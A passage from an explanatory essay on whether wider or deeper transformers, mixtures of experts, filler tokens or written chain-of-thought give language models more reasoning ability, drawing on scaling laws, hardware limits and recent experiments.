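Ten thousand tokens is about the length of a scientific paper. Each tenfold increase in length multiplies the compute by several hundred thousand, so length matters more than anything else in the calculation. One of the method's developers put his own central estimate at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take a factor of 1,000. The central estimate corresponds to 72 times GPT-3's width.

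*A proposed method* treats such results as an upper bound on the difficulty of training a model that can think reliably over long texts, because a model might do better science than any person without imitating people so exactly that it couldn't be recognised as a model. Epoch AI warns that the forecasts built on this method don't represent the authors' overall views.

However, the method could also be too optimistic about very wide networks, because it assumes that the floor E is the unpredictability of the text itself. If even 0.01 nats of E are caused by a limitation of transformers or their training, then the output of a network of any width could be distinguished from real text after about 100 tokens. The uncertainty in E is larger than 0.01 nats, so the data can't rule this out.

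Lunt's own estimate in *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* is a millionfold shortfall, a "very rough guess" starting from GPT-4.5. If the computing power available to AI grows 2.25-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes 17 years. Lunt takes that rate from the *AI 2027* forecast and considers it aggressive. Epoch AI measures 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold chips, and at that rate the increase would take 15 years.

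He reasons from AlphaGo Zero, which took billions of times as much computation to train as to play one game. The ratio for language models is similar, since training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 22 billion times as much computation as writing a 2,000-token answer. In his view, each new problem would take roughly as much computation as one training run.

But companies already pay for training runs. Grok 4's would cost $500 million, which is a low price for a cure for cancer, and it used about 3,000 times as much compute as Gwern's source gives for AlphaGo Zero. Lunt's analogy therefore doesn't explain why the machine has to wait for a millionfold increase. He may be assuming that cancer is far harder than Go, or that the machine must routinely do this kind of thinking for all sorts of problems. He also points out that a computer can simulate Go quickly but can't simulate the human body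 nearly as well. That is a good reason for pessimism, but it concerns experiments more than computing power.

His estimate isn't about width, either. If someone spent a million times GPT-4.5's training compute on a wider network, and increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, the network would be only 32 times as wide as GPT-4.5.

### What a tenfold increase buys

These large sums buy such modest widths because compute grows with the fourth power of width. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows. In the 2020 formula that Gwern used, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes 1.9 million times the compute. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord observed that the scaling laws that encouraged companies to spend billions show very poor returns, yet the models this spending produced were much more capable.

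Training compute for leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which by the same formula would have cut the loss by only about a third. The later formula predicts slightly more improvement, with each tenfold increase in compute removing about a third of the loss above a fixed floor.

Gwern had already offered a solution to the paradox, which is that a small fall in average loss can hide a large gain in ability. A model learns the simple regularities of language first, such as spelling and common phrases, and those left to learn affect few words. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right would beat one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require most of what people mean by intelligence. This is plausible and fits what happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but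 Gwern also admitted that the argument felt "too much like a magic trick", since a network might just go on absorbing more facts.

Methods improved as well as size. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which amounts to a factor of roughly 500 over six years. Better methods reduce the cost of an ability, but they don't make a network of a given width any cheaper, and mostly give companies a reason to build a smaller one.

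Raffel, a computer scientist, thinks companies may stop scaling language models because it isn't worth the money. He compares the models to airliners. By the 1960s, planes had been getting faster for decades, and Boeing's main ambition was a supersonic airliner, while the 747 was a lesser project. Sixty years later, airliners still look like the 747, because halving Atlantic crossing times doesn't justify the expense and noise of supersonic flight. Raffel also cites a programmer who asked a leading model to fix a small display bug. The model built an elaborate testing system before changing two lines, and a weaker model with suitable tools might have done the job better.

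This is a plateau in demand, which doesn't quite fit either of Lunt's two senses. The comparison works for everyday tasks, where a good answer has limited value. It works less well for cancer, since a drug company would gladly pay more for a model that found better drugs. Raffel says training costs grow fivefold a year, but Epoch AI gives that figure for compute and 3.5-fold for cost.

### Why width suits the hardware

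One reason engineers built GPT-3 so wide, despite the expense, is that a given number of parameters is easier to handle in wide layers than in many layers. Lunt mentioned this in passing, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) gives the details.

A graphics chip spends time both on arithmetic and on fetching numbers from memory. Multiplying two tables with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² reads and writes. The chip therefore does 2d/3 operations for every number it moves, which is 667 when d is 1,000 and 8,192 when d is GPT-3's 12,288. When the tables are large, the chip can do nearly all of the fetching during the arithmetic, but when they are small it sits idle while it waits for data.

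Wide layers are also easy to divide among chips. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of a layer's tables, and all the chips work on the same layer at once. They must combine their results after every one or two multiplications, which requires very fast connections, but none has to wait for another chip to finish a different layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers. A later chip can't start until an earlier one has passed on its output, so engineers split the training text into small batches and feed them through in sequence to keep every chip busy. Large runs combine both methods with a third, in which groups of chips process different text. The training run for Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 64 such groups, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

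Extra layers cause a delay that extra chips can't remove. Suppose signals take a time s to pass between chips. Each training step involves a forward and a backward pass with two exchanges per layer, so it lasts at least 4 × n × s for n layers. With B tokens per step, training N parameters on 20N tokens takes 20N/B steps. If the run has to finish within a time t, then

N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × n × s)

For a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, Epoch AI calculates a limit of about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips can't raise this limit, which is inversely proportional to the number of layers and doesn't depend on width. With 96 layers and the other values unchanged, the network could be about 50 times as wide as GPT-3. Doubling the number of layers to 192 would halve both the maximum width, to about 25 times that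 of GPT-3, and the number of parameters.

Designers can relax this limit by processing more tokens in each step, which Epoch AI thinks is a more likely solution than keeping networks shallow. Epoch AI also found that the number of layers in the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained rose roughly as N^0.27, though nobody had tested whether this was the best policy.

Training runs reach another limit at a smaller size, because it is difficult to move data fast enough. With 2024 hardware, runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 15 trillion parameters, start to waste much of their chips' capacity. The tenfold-wider GPT-3 is just past that point. Larger steps might also raise this limit, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. So hardware favours width over depth for a given number of parameters, but doubling the width still quadruples that number.

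### Width that is mostly switched off

The formula C ≈ 6ND assumes that every weight works on every token. A mixture of experts breaks that link. Engineers divide each feed-forward layer into many blocks, the experts, and add a small router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. For a layer with m experts, the step becomes

x → x + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_mE_m(x)

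where E₁ is the output of the first expert and the router sets nearly all of the g's to zero. The network skips any expert whose g is zero, so adding experts makes the layer wider at almost no cost in arithmetic.

DeepSeek published the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, so we can compare it with GPT-3. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, the feed-forward part has 257 experts, each 2,048 values wide. One expert runs for every token, and the router chooses 8 of the other 256 for each token.

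| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 37 billion |
| Total feed-forward width | 49,152 | 526,336 |
| Feed-forward width used per token | 49,152 | 18,432 |

DeepSeek-V3 is almost 11 times as wide as the network that Lunt called insanely wide when measured by total width, but less than half as wide when measured by active width. Later models have gone further in the same direction. Mistral Large 4, from 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, so it has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 28% as much computation per token.

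This is the best reply to the argument that width costs too much. A network 100 times as wide as GPT-3 that used the same fraction of its weights as Mistral Large 4 would have 1,740 trillion parameters, with 81 trillion active. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 8 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $800 billion instead of $360 trillion. Governments have spent comparable amounts on wars. The estimate is likely too low, because a network with so many idle weights probably needs more text to train them all. If the text had to grow with the total number of parameters, training would cost $17 trillion.

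The weights also have to be stored in memory. At one byte each, 1,740 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 22,000 H100 chips. Engineers place different experts on different chips, so every layer has to send each token to the right chips and collect the results. A mixture of experts therefore trades much of the arithmetic for more memory and communication. In the extreme case, each possible input would have its own tiny expert, and the network would be the lookup table described earlier, which needs hardly any arithmetic but an impossible amount of storage.

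### What the extra experts are good for

The lookup table suggests that idle weights should be better at storing facts than at reasoning, and experiments largely support this. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study of invented biographies, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored about three-quarters as many facts per parameter as an ordinary model, which uses all of them.

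Samy Jelassi and colleagues compared the two abilities in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024). When they added experts while holding the number of active parameters constant, performance kept rising on tasks that depend on memory but levelled off on reasoning tasks. More experts helped much more with general-knowledge questions than with mathematics. They also proved that no number of experts of a certain width can solve some problems about graphs (points joined by links) that an ordinary transformer only slightly wider can solve.

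A possible objection is that these models were trained on too little text for their size. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by Taishi Nakamura and colleagues, varied the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts chosen per token. Recall improved as total parameters increased. Reasoning depended more on active compute. When two models had the same training loss, the one that used more compute per token reasoned better. Reasoning also depended on having enough text per parameter, which gives the objection some support. Reinforcement learning and extra computation during answering didn't change the pattern.

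These results imply that widening Lunt's hypothetical network with extra experts would help less than the parameter count suggests. The experts would let it store far more biology at a tolerable cost, but reasoning would still require many active parameters, whose cost rises steeply, as the first table shows.

Memory and reasoning aren't completely separate, however. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), DeepSeek researchers and their collaborators replaced some of a model's experts with a large lookup table called Engram. The last few tokens serve as the address, so finding an entry takes the same small amount of compute however large the table is. Compared with an ordinary mixture of experts that had the same total parameters and compute, the model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge, as expected, but it also scored 5 points higher on a set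 of difficult reasoning tasks.

Their explanation is that ordinary models use their first layers to reassemble familiar names and phrases from separate tokens. A table can supply these directly, which leaves more layers free for harder work. If that is right, widening the model with a table, which takes very little compute, improved reasoning because it had the same effect as adding depth.

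## Are extra layers worth more than extra width?

Adding layers helps more than adding width in a very shallow network and less in a very deep one. Between those extremes, a network's loss depends much more on its number of parameters than on its ratio of depth to width. Researchers disagree about which shape is best and whether it becomes relatively deeper or wider as networks grow.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported that a network's shape has only a weak effect on its loss. In its tests, a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But loss falls slowly with size. In the paper's formula, it is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so lowering it by 3% takes about 50% more parameters. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues,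 2025) recounts that the best width in Kaplan's tests was about 100 times the number of layers, and that many later designs have kept that ratio. GPT-3's ratio is 128.

Yoav Levine and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020). Up to a certain depth, an extra layer adds far more than widening the network by the same number of parameters. Beyond that depth, the two add about the same. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the width, so doubling the number of especially useful layers requires squaring the width. The best ratio of width to depth should therefore rise as networks get bigger.

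### The case against depth

Fahim and Karim (2026) went further in *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that extra layers can make a network worse. By their rule, GPT-3 is about four times too deep, whereas Lunt called it very shallow.

Their explanation concerns the error signal that training sends from the last layer back to the first to determine how each weight should change. They measured this signal after 1,000 training steps and found that it weakened exponentially as it travelled back. It crossed more layers in wider networks before falling to 37% of its strength, with the number of layers growing roughly as the width to the power 0.44. In a deep, narrow network, the layers nearest the input would therefore receive a faint signal and learn little, though they take as much computation to run as the others.

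Fahim and Karim trained 30 transformers with 27 million to about 7 billion parameters. The 18 smaller ones each trained on 6.4 billion tokens, and the larger ones on up to 140 billion. One series kept 16 layers and changed only the width:

| Width | Parameters | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38.5 million | 3.929 | |
| 512 | 102 million | 3.435 | 0.494 |
| 1,024 | 305 million | 3.128 | 0.307 |
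| 1,536 | 609 million | 3.049 | 0.079 |

Every increase in width lowered the loss, but with diminishing returns, even allowing for the smaller last step. Another series kept the width at 512 and varied the depth. The loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24, although the 24-layer network had 25% more parameters.

The larger networks are more useful for judging shape, because each group contains networks of roughly equal size.

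| Approximate size | Shallowest network | Best network | Deepest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12 layers: 2.847 | 24 layers: 2.821 | 80 layers: 2.978 |
| 3 billion parameters | 16 layers: 2.553 | 40 layers: 2.519 | 72 layers: 2.681 |
| 7 billion parameters | | 32 layers: 2.298 | 64 layers: 2.417 |

The main result is the comparison at 7 billion parameters, where Fahim and Karim tried only two shapes. The deeper network's loss was 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer network's, so the 32-layer network gave the correct next token about 13% more probability on average. This is a large difference. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, shrinking a network trained on 140 billion tokens from 7 billion parameters to about 1.6 billion would raise its loss by the same amount.

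Fahim and Karim conclude that the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth as C^0.12, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network would be 2.2 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

### Problems with the evidence

Fahim and Karim derived those two exponents from constants in Kaplan's paper instead of fitting them to their own results, so the 30 networks aren't evidence for them. The derivation also doesn't work. It assumes a network shallow enough that depth carries no penalty, but then the loss depends only on the total number of parameters, so no shape is better than another. Putting Kaplan's constants into Fahim and Karim's final formula gives an exponent of about 0.28 for both width and depth.

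They did fit a loss formula to the 30 networks, with a term A/N^α for the benefit of more parameters. The estimate of α is 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.65. Because the interval includes zero, the fit doesn't establish that adding parameters helps, though the results in both tables leave little doubt that it does.

The conclusion about GPT-3 depends on a rule of thumb that limits depth to 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, or 23 layers for GPT-3. Width to the power of 0.44 fits the measured error signals much better than a logarithm does. If the limit starts at the rule's 15 layers for a width of 512 and grows with that power, it reaches around 60 layers for GPT-3. The best network with 3 billion parameters also exceeds the rule's limit, with 40 layers rather than 19.

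Each result comes from a single run, and every run used the same random seed, so a bad shape is hard to tell apart from an unlucky run. This matters most for the small networks. With 32 layers and a width of 512, the loss came back down to 3.441, only 0.006 above the 16-layer result, whereas the theory predicts that the penalty keeps growing with depth. Fahim and Karim write that they found no "width delusion", but widening their 2-layer network from 1,024 to 1,536 raised its loss from 3.542 to 3.558. The wider network's loss was also 0.15 nats higher than that of a network of nearly equal size with 8 layers and a width of 1,024, so having too few layers can evidently raise the loss as much as having too many.

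The paper also gives two sizes for the 64-layer network, 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in others. The 32-layer network has 6.86 billion, so the inconsistency affects which network is larger. The training log lists a width of 2,816 for the 64-layer network, which fits the lower figure. But by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the difference between 6.38 billion and 6.86 billion parameters would account for only about 0.005 of the 0.12 nats.

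The learning rate is a more serious problem. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape and tested other rates only with 16 layers. A rate that suits 32 layers may be wrong for 64, so a deep network can do badly because of its learning rate rather than its shape. They acknowledge that methods for stabilising deep networks might raise the depth at which extra layers start to make a model worse.

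### Training that suits deep networks

Dey and colleagues tested such a method. In an ordinary transformer, each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to the token's vector at full strength. More layers therefore mean more additions, and settings chosen for a shallow network stop working well. Their method, CompleteP, divides each addition by the number of layers, L:

h → h + F(h)/L

where h is the token's vector and F(h) is the block's output. CompleteP also adjusts the learning rates and several other settings for depth. The best learning rate for a 2-layer network remained the best at 128 layers, which was not true of the three other schemes they tried.

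One of those schemes divides by √L instead of L, and Dey and colleagues use a toy example to show why it wastes depth. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights in turn. When training changes both weights, the effect on the output has a simple part, from each change separately, and a joint part, from the two changes multiplied together. In a 100-layer network that divides by √L, the joint part is only about a tenth as large as the simple part, and it is even smaller in deeper networks, so the blocks learn little more than linear adjustments. Dividing by L allows bigger changes to the weights, which keeps the two parts about equal in size at any depth.

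They compared CompleteP with Yang and Hu's maximal-update scheme, which adjusts training for width but not for depth. These are the losses for two shapes with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training scheme | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal update | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP cut the penalty for extreme depth from 0.084 to 0.044 nats in a 179-layer network. In the Depth Delusion experiments, an 80-layer network with 1 billion parameters had a loss 0.157 nats higher than the best shape did. The 179-layer network is narrower and has more than twice as many layers, yet its penalty is just over a quarter as large. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the harm Fahim and Karim attribute to depth comes from how they trained their deep networks.

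Even with better training, the deepest network still wasn't the best. The best shape was the same under both schemes, and its width grew faster than its depth as models got larger. Between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the best depth doubled from 16 to 32 layers, while the best width nearly quadrupled from 512 to 1,984. This agrees with Levine's prediction and, in general direction, with Fahim and Karim.

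### Disagreement about the best shape

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in much smaller networks. They compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. On their fitted curve, the best depth grows as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters.

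Sun and colleagues used an unusual setup. Their networks read text one byte at a time, with only 256 bytes in view, and they did not tune the training separately for each depth. Dey and colleagues found that 16 layers worked best at 50 million parameters, so the two studies disagree even where their model sizes overlap. Extending the fitted curve to GPT-3's size would give about 1,350 layers, but GPT-3 is 3,500 times larger than the biggest network used to fit the curve. Sun and colleagues say they are not proposing a rule for large models.

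The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer network with a 9-layer one, each with about 1 billion parameters. The 36-layer network was consistently better. Since the two were about the same size, the 9-layer network must have been about twice as wide as the other, which would make its width about 340 times its depth. This is evidence against very wide networks, but it doesn't conflict with the evidence that 80 layers are too many at this size.

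The best shape can also depend on how the layers connect. *Depth Memory* (2026) tests a modified transformer called LDM in several shapes at two sizes, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. At the smaller size, LDM did best with moderate shapes. At the larger size, it improved steadily as the network became deeper and narrower, while a competing design stopped benefiting from depth.

None of these experiments tested a shape close to the one Lunt imagined. If GPT-3 were a hundred times wider but still had 96 layers, its width would be 12,800 times its depth. In the best shapes Dey and colleagues found, the width was about 30 to 60 times the depth. The ideal ratio may well be higher for a network that large, but there is no reason in these results to think it would be 12,800.

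### Do trained networks use all their layers?

Extra layers might help little because trained networks use them poorly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and usually with ten school mathematics problems.

Csordás and colleagues first measured how much each layer changes the token's vector relative to the vector's size. The changes were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Next they made the model skip one layer while processing the earlier part of a text. When that layer was in the second half, skipping it had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. But skipping it changed the model's prediction for the immediate next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer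 did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and produces few intermediate results for later use.

If the model worked through a problem one layer at a time, longer problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such pattern for harder mathematics problems or for questions that require linking more facts. They also compared a shallow and a deep model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each layer in the deep model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the shallow one, as if the deep model had spread the same calculation over more layers.

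*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same as models grow. Harder tasks didn't increase it, and neither did training models to write long chains of thought. But if the share is constant, a model with twice as many layers still uses about twice as many effectively. Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally scored better, even after controlling for other aspects of scale.

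These findings partly support Lunt. If GPT-3 resembles Llama, it may build on earlier results in only about half of its 96 layers, which would make it effectively shallower than he assumed. But the findings also suggest that simply adding layers is an inefficient remedy. Training may be part of the cause. Every layer adds to the token's vector, so the vector grows, and later layers need larger outputs to change it by the same proportion. Weight decay discourages the large weights that would produce those outputs. Different training might therefore make the later layers more useful.

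### Loss and reasoning can favour different shapes

Fahim and Karim chose their best shapes by loss, as did Sun and colleagues, and this could hide an advantage of depth in reasoning. A deep network might do much better on the few tokens that need a long calculation, but those tokens barely affect its average loss. If it does 0.044 nats worse on everything else, as the 179-layer network did overall, it will look clearly inferior.

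Dey and colleagues also tested their networks on common sense, general knowledge and reading comprehension. With CompleteP, the 32-layer network averaged 55.2% and the 179-layer network 54.3%, the same ranking as for loss. But these tests hardly require long calculations.

Other researchers have found signs that reasoning depends more on depth than knowledge does. According to Csordás and colleagues, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the model got worse at mathematics. Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling task is an extreme case, because a few extra layers helped more than any practical increase in width. But extra layers can bring diminishing returns on reasoning tasks too. Sun and colleagues note that Jackson Petty and colleagues found this when they tested networks of equal size on combining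 familiar elements in new ways.

The theory by Bordelon and colleagues makes this variation less surprising. In their simplified transformer, width and depth reduce separate parts of the loss, and the most compute-efficient network balances the two. The best depth then grows as a power of the width that depends on the statistics of the training data. A network for recalling the biomedical literature might therefore need to be wider than one for following long derivations, even with the same number of parameters.

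### The comparison with the brain

People sometimes cite the human brain as proof that a wide, shallow network can be intelligent. For example, joseph_c argued this way when he or she estimated that a 200-millisecond reaction involves at most 200 neurons in sequence. If the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons formed 200 equal layers, each layer would have 430 million neurons, almost 9,000 times the number of values in GPT-3's widest layer.

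The argument is much older than language models. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people do complicated things, such as recognising a face, in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do these things in fewer than about 100 consecutive steps, a limit that became known as the 100-step rule. Programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks, so they concluded that the brain must do an enormous amount of work in parallel. At five milliseconds per neuron, joseph_c's 200-millisecond reaction would allow only 40 steps.

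The rule shows that great width and little depth are enough for fast perception and skilled reactions. As Lunt objected, it doesn't cover slower thinking. When another commenter suggested that people produce clever jokes too quickly for much looping, Lunt replied that stand-up comedians write for hours every day to get about one hour of good material a year. He thought a quick joke usually came from luck, an easy audience or a familiar format with new details.

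Lunt also claimed that 200 steps through a recurrent network are much "deeper" than 200 steps through a feed-forward one. This is wrong if the two networks are equally wide, because a feed-forward network can copy 200 steps of a recurrent network by using the recurrent network's weights in each of its 200 layers. The recurrent network's advantage is that it can continue after step 200 without more layers.

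At five milliseconds per step, an hour of thought has room for 720,000 sequential steps. It should be compared with GPT-3 writing a long text rather than with a single pass through its 96 layers. Each pass depends on the token before it, so when GPT-3 writes 2,000 tokens, the signal goes through 192,000 layers in sequence.

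## What do repeated passes add that width does not?

Repeated passes let a model build on its own results, so it can take more sequential steps as its text gets longer. Widening a layer adds almost no sequential steps. Researchers have measured the difference by comparing how models do on similar problems when they can and cannot write out their working.

### Arithmetic without written steps

Recent models can do a surprising amount without writing anything down. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked 13 models to answer arithmetic problems immediately. One task combined five to seven nested operations, and another was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples. In a second version, the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer, as filler that carried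 no information about the problem. These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the models:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
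| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

These scores are all consistent with the theoretical limits on a single pass. Seven nested operations need only a few sequential steps, and multiplication is in TC0, the class of problems that a fixed number of layers can handle.

GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores call for some caution. Baherwani and colleagues switched reasoning off through the settings available to outside users, but they couldn't control how each company runs its models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 don't let users write the start of the model's answer, which makes an immediate reply harder to enforce. The researchers present their results as evidence of how filler affects each model, not as a ranking of the models. An eight-digit product also usually takes more than one token, so even an immediate answer can involve several passes.

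### The same model with and without reasoning

The gap is much larger on problems that take many steps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of them without extended thinking, its setting for long reasoning, and 27.3% with it. This isn't a strict single-pass test, because even without extended thinking the model makes a pass for each token of the solution it writes.

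A model can also make repeated passes by trying a move, checking it and correcting its mistakes. Working this way without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 solved 30.0%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, solved only 3.3%. Both solved 0.3% on the direct test, so all the measured progress between them without extended thinking came from better use of repeated attempts.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They wrote logs of one user joining and leaving projects, mixed in similar entries about other users, and asked which projects the first user belonged to at the end. When the answer depended on two or more changes, Qwen3.8-27B was right 77% of the time in one pass and 96% when it could reason first. With 16 changes, the scores were 77% and 100%.

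A further experiment suggests that a single pass can handle 16 changes. Yang and colleagues gave variations of the task to Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options in one pass. Jev got 61% right with 16 changes. It got 100% when the researchers deleted the other users' entries, and 99% when they gathered the user's entries at the end of the log and replaced the rest with essay text. Jev could combine 16 changes but had trouble keeping similar records apart. A model that writes can first copy out the relevant entries, which gives it something like the cleaned-up log. Writing may therefore help a model focus on the right entries as well as work through them in order. One small model, with 4 billion parameters, got only 67% on the cleaned-up log, so it also had trouble combining the changes.

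Yang and colleagues also graded 738 realistic decisions by how many tokens of reasoning Qwen3.8-27B needed to solve them. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on decisions that took fewer than 250 tokens to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Qwen stayed above 94% throughout, partly because the researchers had dropped the items it usually got wrong. They then trained one-pass models from two starting points, an ordinary model and one that had already learned to reason in text. Starting from the reasoning model gave no better results on the realistic decisions and worse results on the logs, so learning to reason in text doesn't automatically make a model better at reasoning in one pass.

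Size may not close the gap either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many items each of six models could count. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model could count about twice as many as the smaller one when both wrote out their reasoning, but it had no such advantage when both answered immediately. Two of the six models showed no change with reasoning, and a version of Gemma 4 lost 40% of its capacity because it kept rechecking its total until it ran out of tokens.

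### Two facts in one pass

Questions that chain two facts are a simple test of sequential work inside a single pass. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models identify the singer internally, and weaker evidence that they then take the second step.

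A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, which Allen-Zhu wrote without Li, tested networks with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-step lookup. Each prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. All the information was in seven short sentences, so the models didn't fail for lack of stored knowledge.

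Larger models do better at combining facts, but not always. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) taught models invented facts so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answer. Without writing out the link, models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly and then fails to use it in its later layers. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues that suggests why. The link usually appears in early layers and the second fact in later ones. When Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong. The network apparently contained the missing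 fact, but in layers the signal had already passed.

A network could avoid this by storing the same facts in both early and late layers. That would take up twice as much space, and a question with ten links might need ten copies, spread over ten groups of layers. Extra width could provide the room, since the space needed grows only in proportion to the number of links. But the network would still run out of layers, and it would have to learn each fact several times during training. Writing "Stevie Wonder" avoids these problems, because the next pass starts from the first layer and can use the same stored facts again.

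### Extra passes without a message

A model that reasons in text makes extra passes and also writes down results that later passes can read. Filler tokens help to separate the two because they give the model the extra passes without the written results.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not help two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but leaves open whether larger models might learn to use it. Ryan Greenblatt later found that some recent models benefit from filler without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three links. Baherwani and colleagues note that repeating the question also worked as filler in Greenblatt's tests.

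Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, whose internal values researchers can inspect:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

They then worked out which token each of the models' internal vectors would predict at each layer. When a model added the numbers from two facts, the first number appeared at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

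With filler, the intermediate values in the chain of equations appeared across the layers in the same order as without it, but were spread over more tokens. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler result is expected from the architecture, because filler is known in advance, so the software can process all of it at once and the signal still crosses each layer only once. Filler resembles extra width more than extra depth because it gives the model more places to work in but no more steps.

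Filler can improve results a lot, but Baherwani and colleagues found that written reasoning improved them much more on the same problems. Some of the benefit of filler may not come from extra calculation, because on one version of the multiplication task it still helped when the researchers blocked its access to the question.

### Why written steps add depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to compare the number of steps that different designs allow. They break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They exclude enormous lookup tables by limiting the size of the circuit. For a transformer with L layers and a width of D that reads T tokens, the longest sequence in one pass grows at most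 in proportion to

L × (log T + log D)

Doubling the number of layers doubles the whole expression, but width appears only inside a logarithm because the network can add many numbers in pairs, round by round. Adding 12,288 numbers, GPT-3's model width, takes 14 rounds. If the network were 100 times as wide, it would take 21. The wider network would have 10,000 times as many parameters, but the seven extra rounds would only complete a larger sum, not let the network take another step in an argument.

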